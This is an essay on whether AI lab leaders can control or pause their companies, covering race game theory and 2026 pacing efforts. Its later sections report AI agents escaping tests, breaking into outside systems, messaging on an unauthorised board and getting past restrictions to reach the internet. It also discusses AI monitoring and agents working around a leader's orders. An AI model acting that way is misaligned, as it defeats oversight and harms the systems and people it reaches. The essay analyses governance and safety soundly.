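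If Stross is right, the heads of the AI labs would be in charge of one runaway machine while they build another. But the comparison between companies and AI has serious weaknesses, and Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out most of them. One is that companies are much better than individuals only at work that many people can share. Boeing's engineers can together design a far better airliner than any one of them could. But in 2010, a company as big as Microsoft could have done little better at the board game Go than its strongest player. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against "the World".

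Arbital suggests that business strategy is more like Go than like designing aircraft, and that companies often seem worse at strategy than their own chief executives. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* likewise describes corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense. This makes it hard to believe that a company outwits its chief executive.

The main objection to treating a company as an agent in its own right is that companies don't pursue one coherent aim. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because she is afraid of prison, or let a rival get ahead because she is lazy. If a company had a competitor's chief executive murdered, most of the benefit would go to people who hadn't taken the risk. Directors and employees want their company to survive, but they will do only a limited amount for it. Even tobacco companies, which have done great harm, depend on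 people who would refuse to help kill everyone, including themselves.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that a company doesn't need a plan to grow. If its managers keep whatever raises revenue, it can become better at gaining resources than any one person in it could be. This is probably true, but a chief executive could still change the managers' targets, and the only resistance from within this process would come from the people who had gained from it.

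### The reply in *Gradual Disempowerment*

The objection that companies depend on people would fail if companies stopped depending on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests fairly well mainly because they could not work without people. Wages have made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century, so producers have had to sell things that workers want. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can refuse to shoot. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

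If AI can do the work, this protection weakens, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to give this work to AI, because a firm that requires people to check its decisions will be slower than one that lets AI make them. They also expect leaders who resist this change to lose their positions to leaders who accept it.

This is a good answer to the critics of "slow AI". They are right that the people inside a company limit what it will do, but the limit may not last. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this type and notes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. That assumption matters a great deal when asking whether a lab's leader could stop, because a successful slowdown would be an interruption. Kulveit and colleagues describe what is likely to happen if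 nobody stops, so their account is not evidence that nobody can stop.

### When AI does the lab's work

Kulveit and colleagues discuss the power to refuse orders mostly in the context of states, but their point also applies to an AI lab. The staff's threat to leave OpenAI in 2023 worked because the company could not run without them. If OpenAI had employed only 50 people and AI agents had done the rest of the work, the directors could have kept the company running without Altman even if all 50 had left.

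Automation therefore strengthens whoever has the legal right to give orders. It helps a board against a popular chief executive, and a chief executive against her staff. A leader would need fewer people's consent to slow down or to go faster, and one who wanted to go faster would have fewer cautious researchers to persuade.

A chief executive who replaced her workers with AI models would still depend on others. Her lab would need chips for its ordinary work as well as for training, so she would rely even more on the companies that supply computing power. Investors could still refuse to pay for it.

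Automation also affects what the chief executive knows. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast, large-scale and complex for people to supervise closely. Suppose she bans large training runs, but the lab's AI agents still have instructions to improve the model and get much the same result from thousands of small experiments. In a lab staffed by people, someone would probably complain to her or to a journalist, but in an automated lab she might have to rely on another AI to tell her what the agents had done. She would be in the same position as directors who learn about their company mostly from a chief executive who has reasons to tell them less.

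How much this matters depends on what the leader orders. An order to switch off a building full of chips is fairly easy to check and would become easier to enforce as the staff shrank. An order to keep working but avoid developing certain dangerous abilities is much harder to check. A leader might wrongly believe for months that her lab was obeying it.

*A model of the final phase*, a speculative post about the AI companies, takes the idea further. It proposes that readers imagine each company's AI in place of its chief executive, so that ChatGPT makes OpenAI's decisions and Altman passes them on. The post suggests that this may already be half true, because the leaders surely ask their own models for advice. But Altman still has control in the sense used here if he could reject the advice and the company would follow him. He may lose the habit of forming his own view, though, and a leader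 who never disagrees with her adviser will not find out whether she could overrule it.

### What is left of "partially autonomous"

The claim that nobody steers the company as a whole holds up best, in its milder form. Coalitions bargain, managers pursue separate targets, and companies end up doing things that no one decided on, as Intel did when its factories shifted production away from memory chips. This limits how well a leader can redirect a company, but it is a much weaker obstacle to stopping a single project if the leader keeps checking that it has stopped.

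Companies have aims of their own only in a limited sense. A company can reach a conclusion that most of its directors reject, and its past decisions can bind it. But there is no good evidence that companies pursue growth against the wishes of everyone in them. When a cancelled project comes back, it is usually because some people wanted it back. That explanation may no longer be enough as AI takes over more of the work, because AI agents could keep pursuing a goal that nobody at the company still wants.

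The claim that companies pick leaders who suit them depends on what founders, investors and boards do, not on whether a company has a mind of its own.

### Whether the leader is still responsible

List argues for blaming companies as well as people, so a company's partial autonomy need not excuse its leader. His example is the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy from top to bottom, but nobody bore legal responsibility on a scale that matched the harm. In his view, a company can be responsible if it is able to make moral judgements and act on them, has the information it needs, and has a real choice. A company with the right procedures could meet all three conditions.

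Not everyone agrees. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* grants for the sake of argument that companies can bear moral responsibility, but maintains that blaming them conflicts with liberal values and achieves nothing useful that people could not achieve in other ways. Axeman, in a dissertation on French, raises the possibility that people who blame a company are really blaming its decision makers, or trying to make it pay.

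Neither side of this debate does much to excuse a chief executive. If companies can't be responsible, the blame falls on people or on nobody. Even if companies can be responsible, List thinks individuals share responsibility for what a group does if they knowingly and willingly carried out its decisions, authorised them or designed the organisation. The head of an AI lab usually does the first two, and a founder such as Amodei has done all three.

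List shows why it is a weak defence for a chief executive to say that she made no difference because the board would have replaced her with someone who gave the same order. Suppose five directors vote four to one to release a dangerous model. Each of the four can truthfully say that the model would have been released without their vote, so if only people who change the outcome are responsible, nobody is. On a better test, someone contributes to a result if their action was a necessary part of some set of actions that was enough to produce it. Any three of the four votes were enough, and each vote was necessary to a set of three, so all four directors contributed.

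By the same test, a chief executive who orders a training run has contributed to it even if her successor would have ordered it too. She lacked control if the run would have happened anyway, but her responsibility depends partly on what she did. She can also refuse. Pettit, who believes in group agents more firmly than most, still holds that it is up to the individual whether to act on the group's behalf. He calls the idea that a group could take over a member's mind, as demons are supposed to, "clearly crazy".

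Ignorance is a better excuse, since List holds an agent responsible only if it has the relevant information or reasonable access to it. A leader who could not have known what her lab's AI agents were doing is less to blame for it. But if she chose to run the lab in a way that left her unable to find out, she is responsible for that choice. List suggests that governments should license powerful organisations only if they can show that they have procedures for judging their own conduct and acting on those judgements. He says that, under such a rule, a ferry company that could not show this should never have been allowed to run ferries.

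## Whether one AI lab, or its leaders together, could leave the race

A chief executive who thinks her successor would restart a cancelled training run may also think a rival lab would train a similar model. Even if her own lab obeyed her completely and kept her in office, another lab could still build what she refused to.

People who say that an AI lab cannot stop often confuse two obstacles. A leader may be unable to stop her company because staff, investors or directors undo her order. Or she may be able to stop it but see no point, because she expects a rival to take its place. One can tell which obstacle a lab faces by asking what it would do if all its rivals closed tomorrow. A lab that would slow down as soon as its leader asked is kept in the race by its rivals, whereas the obstacle is inside the company if the lab would go on training larger models against her wishes.

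In practice, rivals also make a company harder to redirect, because dissatisfied staff and investors can move to them. An AI lab that slows down alone therefore faces both obstacles. If several labs or governments adopt a slowdown together, staff and investors have fewer places to go, but each leader has to trust the others or be able to check on them.

### Two games that look alike

Axios calls the labs' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer slowing down together but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. That description also fits a different game, which is easier to solve. Suppose labs A and B each choose to pause or race, and each scores the four possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each cell of the tables gives A's score first.

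In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab likes racing alone best.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each lab scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and score 2, though both would have scored 3 if they had paused. Promising to pause does not help, because each lab gains by breaking the promise. Both labs racing is the only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can raise its score by changing its own choice alone.

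In an assurance game, each lab prefers to pause if the other does, perhaps because a lab that races alone could still cause a disaster that harms its own people.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria, one in which both labs pause and one in which both race. A's best choice depends on what she expects B to do. If she thinks B will pause with probability *q*, pausing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) to her and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so she should pause if *q* is more than a half. A joint pause is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose A has four, and the pause fails if any one of them keeps racing. If each is 80% likely to pause, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is only 41%. That is less than a half, so A should race, even though every lab wants the pause and would probably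 keep to it.

Labs in an assurance game mainly need good information about one another, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need someone to punish cheating. A law that subtracted two points from the payoff of any lab that raced would make pausing the better choice whatever the other lab did.

### Which game the labs are in

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the danger of a race between countries to build superintelligence makes it an assurance game, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But companies care about more than danger, and some players may prefer a race even to a pause that everyone would join, which game theorists call Deadlock.

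*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models each round of the race as a Deadlock, in which both players earn more if both are unsafe than if both are careful. A player earns 2.4 points for unsafe work while the other is careful, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are careful and 0.6 for being careful alone. Caution is worthwhile only because the danger from unsafe work builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always careful expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68(1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the risk that unsafe work makes a player lose everything. The careful pair does better only if *p* is more than about 13%. The experiment's main finding is that falling behind drives unsafe choices, which suggests that the trailing labs may be the hardest to bring into a pause.

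One reply to Grace's post describes leaders in a Deadlock. It suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic might each prefer a 49% chance of taking over the world, with a 2% chance of destroying it, to a guaranteed half of the world's resources. If losing is worth nothing to a leader, she would take the gamble only if she valued the whole world more than twice as much as half of it. This preference seems odd unless she thinks that sharing with her rival is impossible or that the rival's AI would be a catastrophe.

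*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in a game whose type depends on the amount of danger. Each company chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, slower than racing. While the more advanced company is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment. This risk lasts until safety research catches up, even if the companies pause. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both earn more if they advance together.

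If safety research has just kept up with both companies, they do better by moving at its speed than by racing when the yearly risk of disaster from racing is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β). Suppose, for illustration, that racing together would raise their profits by 20% a year and that safety research moves half as fast as they can. Moving at its speed would halve that growth, so they do better by slowing down if the yearly risk is above roughly 10%. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is an equilibrium at low risk but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, as in an assurance game, and at high risk only restraint is.

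The companies in this model care only about profit, and the result is alarming if real companies are like them. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade could mean as little as 1% a year. With the same invented numbers, that risk would not stop two such companies from racing. Leaders who also care about staying alive would hold back at a much lower risk than these companies would.

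If the labs' public support for binding rules is sincere, it is evidence against a Deadlock. It does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because in both games each lab would rather everyone paused than everyone raced. The best evidence would be what a lab did when it knew its rivals had stopped and it would not be punished for continuing, but nobody has seen that happen. Without that evidence, it would help to know whether labs speed up when a rival delays a model, and whether they accept strict inspection of their own work, since a lab that planned to cheat would want lax inspectors.

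The leaders may disagree about which game they are in. A leader who thinks any lab could lose control of its AI is in an assurance game, where she would most like everyone to stop, but one who thinks only her own lab would be careful enough might most like to keep racing while the others stop.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety each of *n* teams would give up to be the first to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is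 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it adds ε to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*en*), or take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more.

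The table shows the probability of disaster that the model's formulas give when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of where they stand. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. When all the teams know where they stand, the leading team cuts its precautions if the second team is close behind, because otherwise the second team could overtake it by cutting its own.

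Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety does. Only weak teams then take big safety risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge or build trust. AI labs have mostly done the opposite. Anthropic began as a split from OpenAI and later turned down a merger with it. But in their simplified model, there is one winner, only the winner can cause a disaster, and each team chooses its level of safety once. Real labs release one AI model after another and can respond to what their rivals do.

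That difference matters for how much labs should know about each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible, since knowing that a rival is close behind may make a leader cut corners, while knowing that the rival has really paused makes it safer for the leader to pause too. Inspectors who check whether labs are keeping an agreement are therefore more useful than a published ranking of their models.

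### An agreement among five people

In an April 2026 post, Grace asks why real people should be stuck in any of these games. She grants that the claim that nobody can coordinate to stop building dangerous AI sounds believable in the abstract. But she doubts that it applies to Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk, who are rich, powerful and clever and say that the danger is enormous. She asks whether a pause would really not happen if the four talked and decided on it together, and whether they really couldn't win over the other people they needed or work out how to verify and police the agreement.

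She accepts that the leader of China would have to join them, and asks what exactly the problem is. Perhaps none of them can reach him, he is beyond reason, he wants AI however dangerous it is to his own country, or they have nothing he wants. She clearly finds none of these obvious. She adds that one of the four has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, and she does not think the four are bringing their "A game" to this.

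These questions don't prove that an agreement is possible, but they are useful because answering them requires anyone who calls one impossible to name the step at which it would fail. Grace published them before any leading lab had called for a way to pause. Some can be answered from what the labs did over the next eight months.

### From June to December 2026

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute. They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. According to Quartz (2026), Clark and Favaro thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. They wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to agree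 in advance on what would start and end a pause, and on how to verify it. They conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but in a passage quoted in *What's Happening Now* they argued that this would mainly "change who the front-runner is".

In July Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that this body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into other companies' systems. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

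A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies could be close to automating AI research and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

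In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories that day, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By 4 August there were more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* roughly estimates that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. Those shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei and several of his co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's head of AI safety. Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing from the list.

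Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said pacing would be needed "at some point in the future", and Altman said his company had helped to shape the wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the wording was much too soft. He said that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of disaster was 2–20% or above 90%, the authorities would close it immediately.

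The US government set up a voluntary security review for advanced models in early August but refused to slow their development. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Four days later, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and the other three leaders backed it.

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, covers what followed. At the White House on 29 September, the labs signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a 60-to-90-day wait before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training runs and releases. On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far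 AI may surpass people, and Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control. Eleven weeks after the first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

### Where an agreement could fail

Lack of willingness is no longer the main obstacle to a modest slowdown. In 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own, Amodei saw little sense in slowing down. He now thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if the labs use it well.

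But none of the four has proposed the full stop that Grace has in mind. Amodei still says that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. The four also favour different measures. Musk, for instance, has suggested that rival labs review each other's models before release. Berkowitz noted in September that the four had yet to agree on what "slow" means. They also have reasons to distrust each other. One reply to Grace attributes Musk's lack of interest in a deal with Altman to the deal they already made when they founded OpenAI together. Mark Zuckerberg, who is not among Grace's four, could also undermine a pause by continuing to race at Meta.

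The leaders probably have enough authority to impose a short slowdown. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and some staff there and at OpenAI wanted to stop training new models entirely. A halt of several years would be much harder to impose, especially for leaders whose power others can take away. Hassabis would also have to persuade his superiors at Alphabet, since he no longer runs DeepMind's operations.

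Verification is harder than Grace's question implies, but not hopeless. EM360Tech notes that training runs can be harder to detect than missile silos, because the same chips and data centres also do ordinary work. Inspectors inside the labs could see much more. Anthropic has committed to hosting outside evaluators with offices, access badges and company laptops, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have given such evaluators a specific test result to act on. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would pause related work and notify the other labs, which would pause theirs until they had safeguards in place.

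Whether evaluators can verify a promise depends as much on what they have to check as on how much they can see. They could count the chips in use on a large training run fairly easily. Anthropic has also promised not to use a new frontier model for 14 days in research that would make future models more capable, but it exempts safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which work counts as safety. An evaluator would have to judge researchers' intentions, and the same experiment can serve both safety and capabilities.

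American competition law is an obstacle to the private meeting that Grace imagines. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. If all the bakers in a town agreed to bake less bread, they would probably break this law, and Holland & Knight warn that courts could similarly see a pacing agreement as rivals agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection. In December 2024, the federal government withdrew its guidelines on when competitors could cooperate, and it had issued no replacement by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*.

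*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the labs wanted to keep competitors out. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, other current and former officials think existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. But this seems to apply more clearly to sharing information about threats than to agreeing on how fast to develop AI. Lawyers were still arguing about this in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of contributors about it.

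Competition law does not prevent a lab from slowing down on its own, and Congress could require all the labs to do so. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Competition law therefore gives leaders a good reason to involve the government rather than do nothing.

Officials such as Bessent treat China as the decisive step. Amodei agrees that it sets a limit, because he thinks Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed down by more than their lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that lead at six to seven months. But Chinese labs learn from American ones, for example by training on the output of American models and copying methods that already work. Without this help, they would be 13 or 14 months behind.

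ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If the leader slows down, the follower gains less from following. By its analysis, limiting American labs' computing power would shrink their lead but probably not eliminate it, and holding finished models back for longer might not shrink it at all. These estimates are quite uncertain, and Chinese labs could still catch up if the slowdown lasted for years. But the estimates weaken the claim that any American slowdown would let China win the race.

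A deeper halt would need Xi Jinping's agreement, and nothing suggests that the four leaders have seriously sought it. Amodei thinks China and the US could most easily agree to ban narrow uses such as making biological weapons. He expects it would be harder to agree to test models before release, and hardest to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. One reply to Grace suggests that Xi might be freer than the others to stop, since his power depends least on progress in AI. But Chinese observers have reason to be suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic reportedly filed to list its shares only days before its June report.

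Grace's list also leaves out the president of the United States. Four company heads could slow their own labs without his help, but they could hardly negotiate or enforce a treaty with China while his government opposed a pause.

### Is "we cannot stop alone" an excuse?

Sceptics mainly complain that the labs ask for rules they do not really want. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who accused OpenAI of fighting compulsory audits, says that technology companies have long announced one policy while paying lobbyists and trade associations to pursue the opposite. OpenAI says it is preparing safeguards that no government requires yet, such as a formal policy for telling the public about serious AI incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that he would prefer to have such a policy, that the lack of one was "the big issue", and that OpenAI was not alone in lacking one. Neither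 the planned safeguards nor Ball's comments address Bores's accusation about the state bills.

Other critics believe the labs do want rules, but for selfish reasons. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, says that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that large labs can absorb but small companies cannot. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The labs might profit from such rules, but this does not show that their fears are false.

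The belief that no lab can stop alone is convenient for people who would lose billions by stopping. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, a post urging the leaders to back a ban on building superintelligence for now, makes this charge and questions their sincerity, because they had said so little about wanting to coordinate and insisted so firmly that it could never happen. Since September the leaders have talked about coordination a great deal, which partly answers the charge. Amodei's explanation for going to Congress is that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

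A lab's sacrifices are better evidence than essays. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a good part of a lead of several months. Tech Trenches gives less weight to the later six-week delay, because outsiders cannot check the dates and Anthropic still released the products that bring in revenue on time. The company's shares rose by about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, so investors do not seem to have minded, though some of the rise may have come from index funds that had to buy the stock that day. The delay probably did happen, because Anthropic also reported it in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

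A lab has the authority to stop alone, at least for a short pause, so "we cannot stop alone" is false in that sense. The labs' better argument is that stopping alone would achieve little, because a less careful rival would take the lead. That is plausible for a permanent halt, but weaker for a delay of a few weeks or months by the leading lab, which can slow down somewhat and still be ahead. If other American labs learn from the leader as Chinese ones do, its delay would also slow them down a little.

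Some people inside the labs seem to accept this. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that he hoped for and expected voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

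## What happened when AI labs slowed down or refused business

OpenAI had just slowed down voluntarily when Pachocki wrote that. In August 2026, the company said it had stopped part of its training for two weeks and was delaying its largest planned run for longer. Anthropic slowed some of its own work that spring and again that summer, turned down military business, and kept a model from the public for months. None of these decisions came close to taking either company out of the race, but they are the best evidence so far of whether a lab carries out a decision to slow down, and whether staff, investors or rivals then undo it.

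### OpenAI's August pause

That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into other companies' systems. On the night of 6 August, after testing an upcoming model called Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out "critical" abilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI first published the policy behind this threshold, its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, long before any model came near that level.

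OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each project resume once the project met new controls. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release for two weeks. From 7 August it also suspended any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and many of those projects were still suspended on 18 August. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

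Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, other research and work on customers' products continued during the pause. She adds that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

The two-week pause was apparently over by the time the public heard about it, since OpenAI described it in the past tense. The hold on the largest run ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), although some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI did not say when the hold on the largest run began. If it began when the company disclosed the break-in on 21 July, it lasted a little over five weeks. The run seems to have been for later versions of Astra, so the hold would not have delayed Astra itself.

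By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did reach the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model went on sale two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use its strongest cybersecurity abilities.

### What the pause cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is very little for a company that lost $39 billion in 2025. The delay probably cost more, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much.

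Monitoring AI models requires computing power on an ongoing basis. OpenAI now uses other AI systems to check what its models do during training and tests. It estimates that these checks require extra computing equal to roughly 20% of what it takes to run the monitored models, not counting the computing used to adjust them. OpenAI does not monitor everything this way, so the checks use well below a fifth of its total computing.

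This 20% is more likely to last than the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI once promised the Superalignment team, which had to keep asking for its chips. Under the new rules, staff may not run reinforcement learning with tools on a strong model unless monitoring is in place, so a product team that wants the run has to accept the overhead. OpenAI's leaders can still relax the rule, but that would take a decision, whereas the Superalignment team's share could dwindle without one.

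The new procedure also lets people below the chief executive pause work without Altman ordering it or even knowing about it. When the monitors detect what looks like a serious breach, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

### Whether anyone undid it

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff reversed a decision by threatening to leave. In August 2026 the company risked losing people if it did not slow down. Several senior staff responsible for safety or ethics had recently left, among them Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that even more researchers would leave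 if the company did not pause. So the risk of losing employees does not always push a company towards growth. But this pause was short and threatened nobody's job or shares. The same employees might react differently to a long one.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not publicly follow its example at first. On 14 August it said that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. OpenAI nevertheless kept its largest run on hold for another two weeks, which a lab in a simple prisoner's dilemma would not have done. The most likely reason is that another break-in would have hurt OpenAI more than a few weeks' delay, so the pause made sense even without a rival's cooperation.

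On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had slowed down as well, pausing its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models got into real computer systems during tests. Most of that training had resumed by then, but some was probably still on hold when Anthropic said that it would not need a pause. The events of August therefore cannot show what happens to a lab that slows down alone, because the two leading labs were both partly paused.

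There is little sign that OpenAI fell behind technically. Astra's launch won praise as a "generational leap", and five days later OpenAI revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, as Axios reported. Investors already valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI in July, when the pause had barely begun. The pause therefore could not explain OpenAI's lower valuation, though a cynic could suspect the company of using it to excuse disappointing business results.

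OpenAI may have lost ground only in raising money. On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of the work still needed on safety. He also said "we don't feel pressure on that", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026* (2026). Anthropic went ahead with its listing in November, while OpenAI's private funding round fell short of its target.

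But the training pause did not cause that gap, and safety may not have been the main reason for the later listing. The finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told employees in August that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027, perhaps sooner if business picked up, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). She also said the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March gave it flexibility. At the rate of its 2025 loss, that money would last about three years.

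Some investors had reason to welcome the delay. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) explains that hedge funds, pension funds and rich families increasingly buy into companies before they list, hoping to pay less than they would on the stock market. These investors could accept a later listing because they still expected OpenAI to grow, so their reaction doesn't show whether they would have accepted a decision to stop growing.

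### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI stopped training again within a month of restarting its largest run. On 20 September an agent in training got past restrictions meant to keep it off the live internet and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the company stopped that run, then decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. Its safety plan had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would notice if it did.

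OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days, but measures from the incident, so the wider pause was probably a little shorter. The wider pause covered more work than the August pause. OpenAI also permanently stopped training the model involved, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised what the model did.

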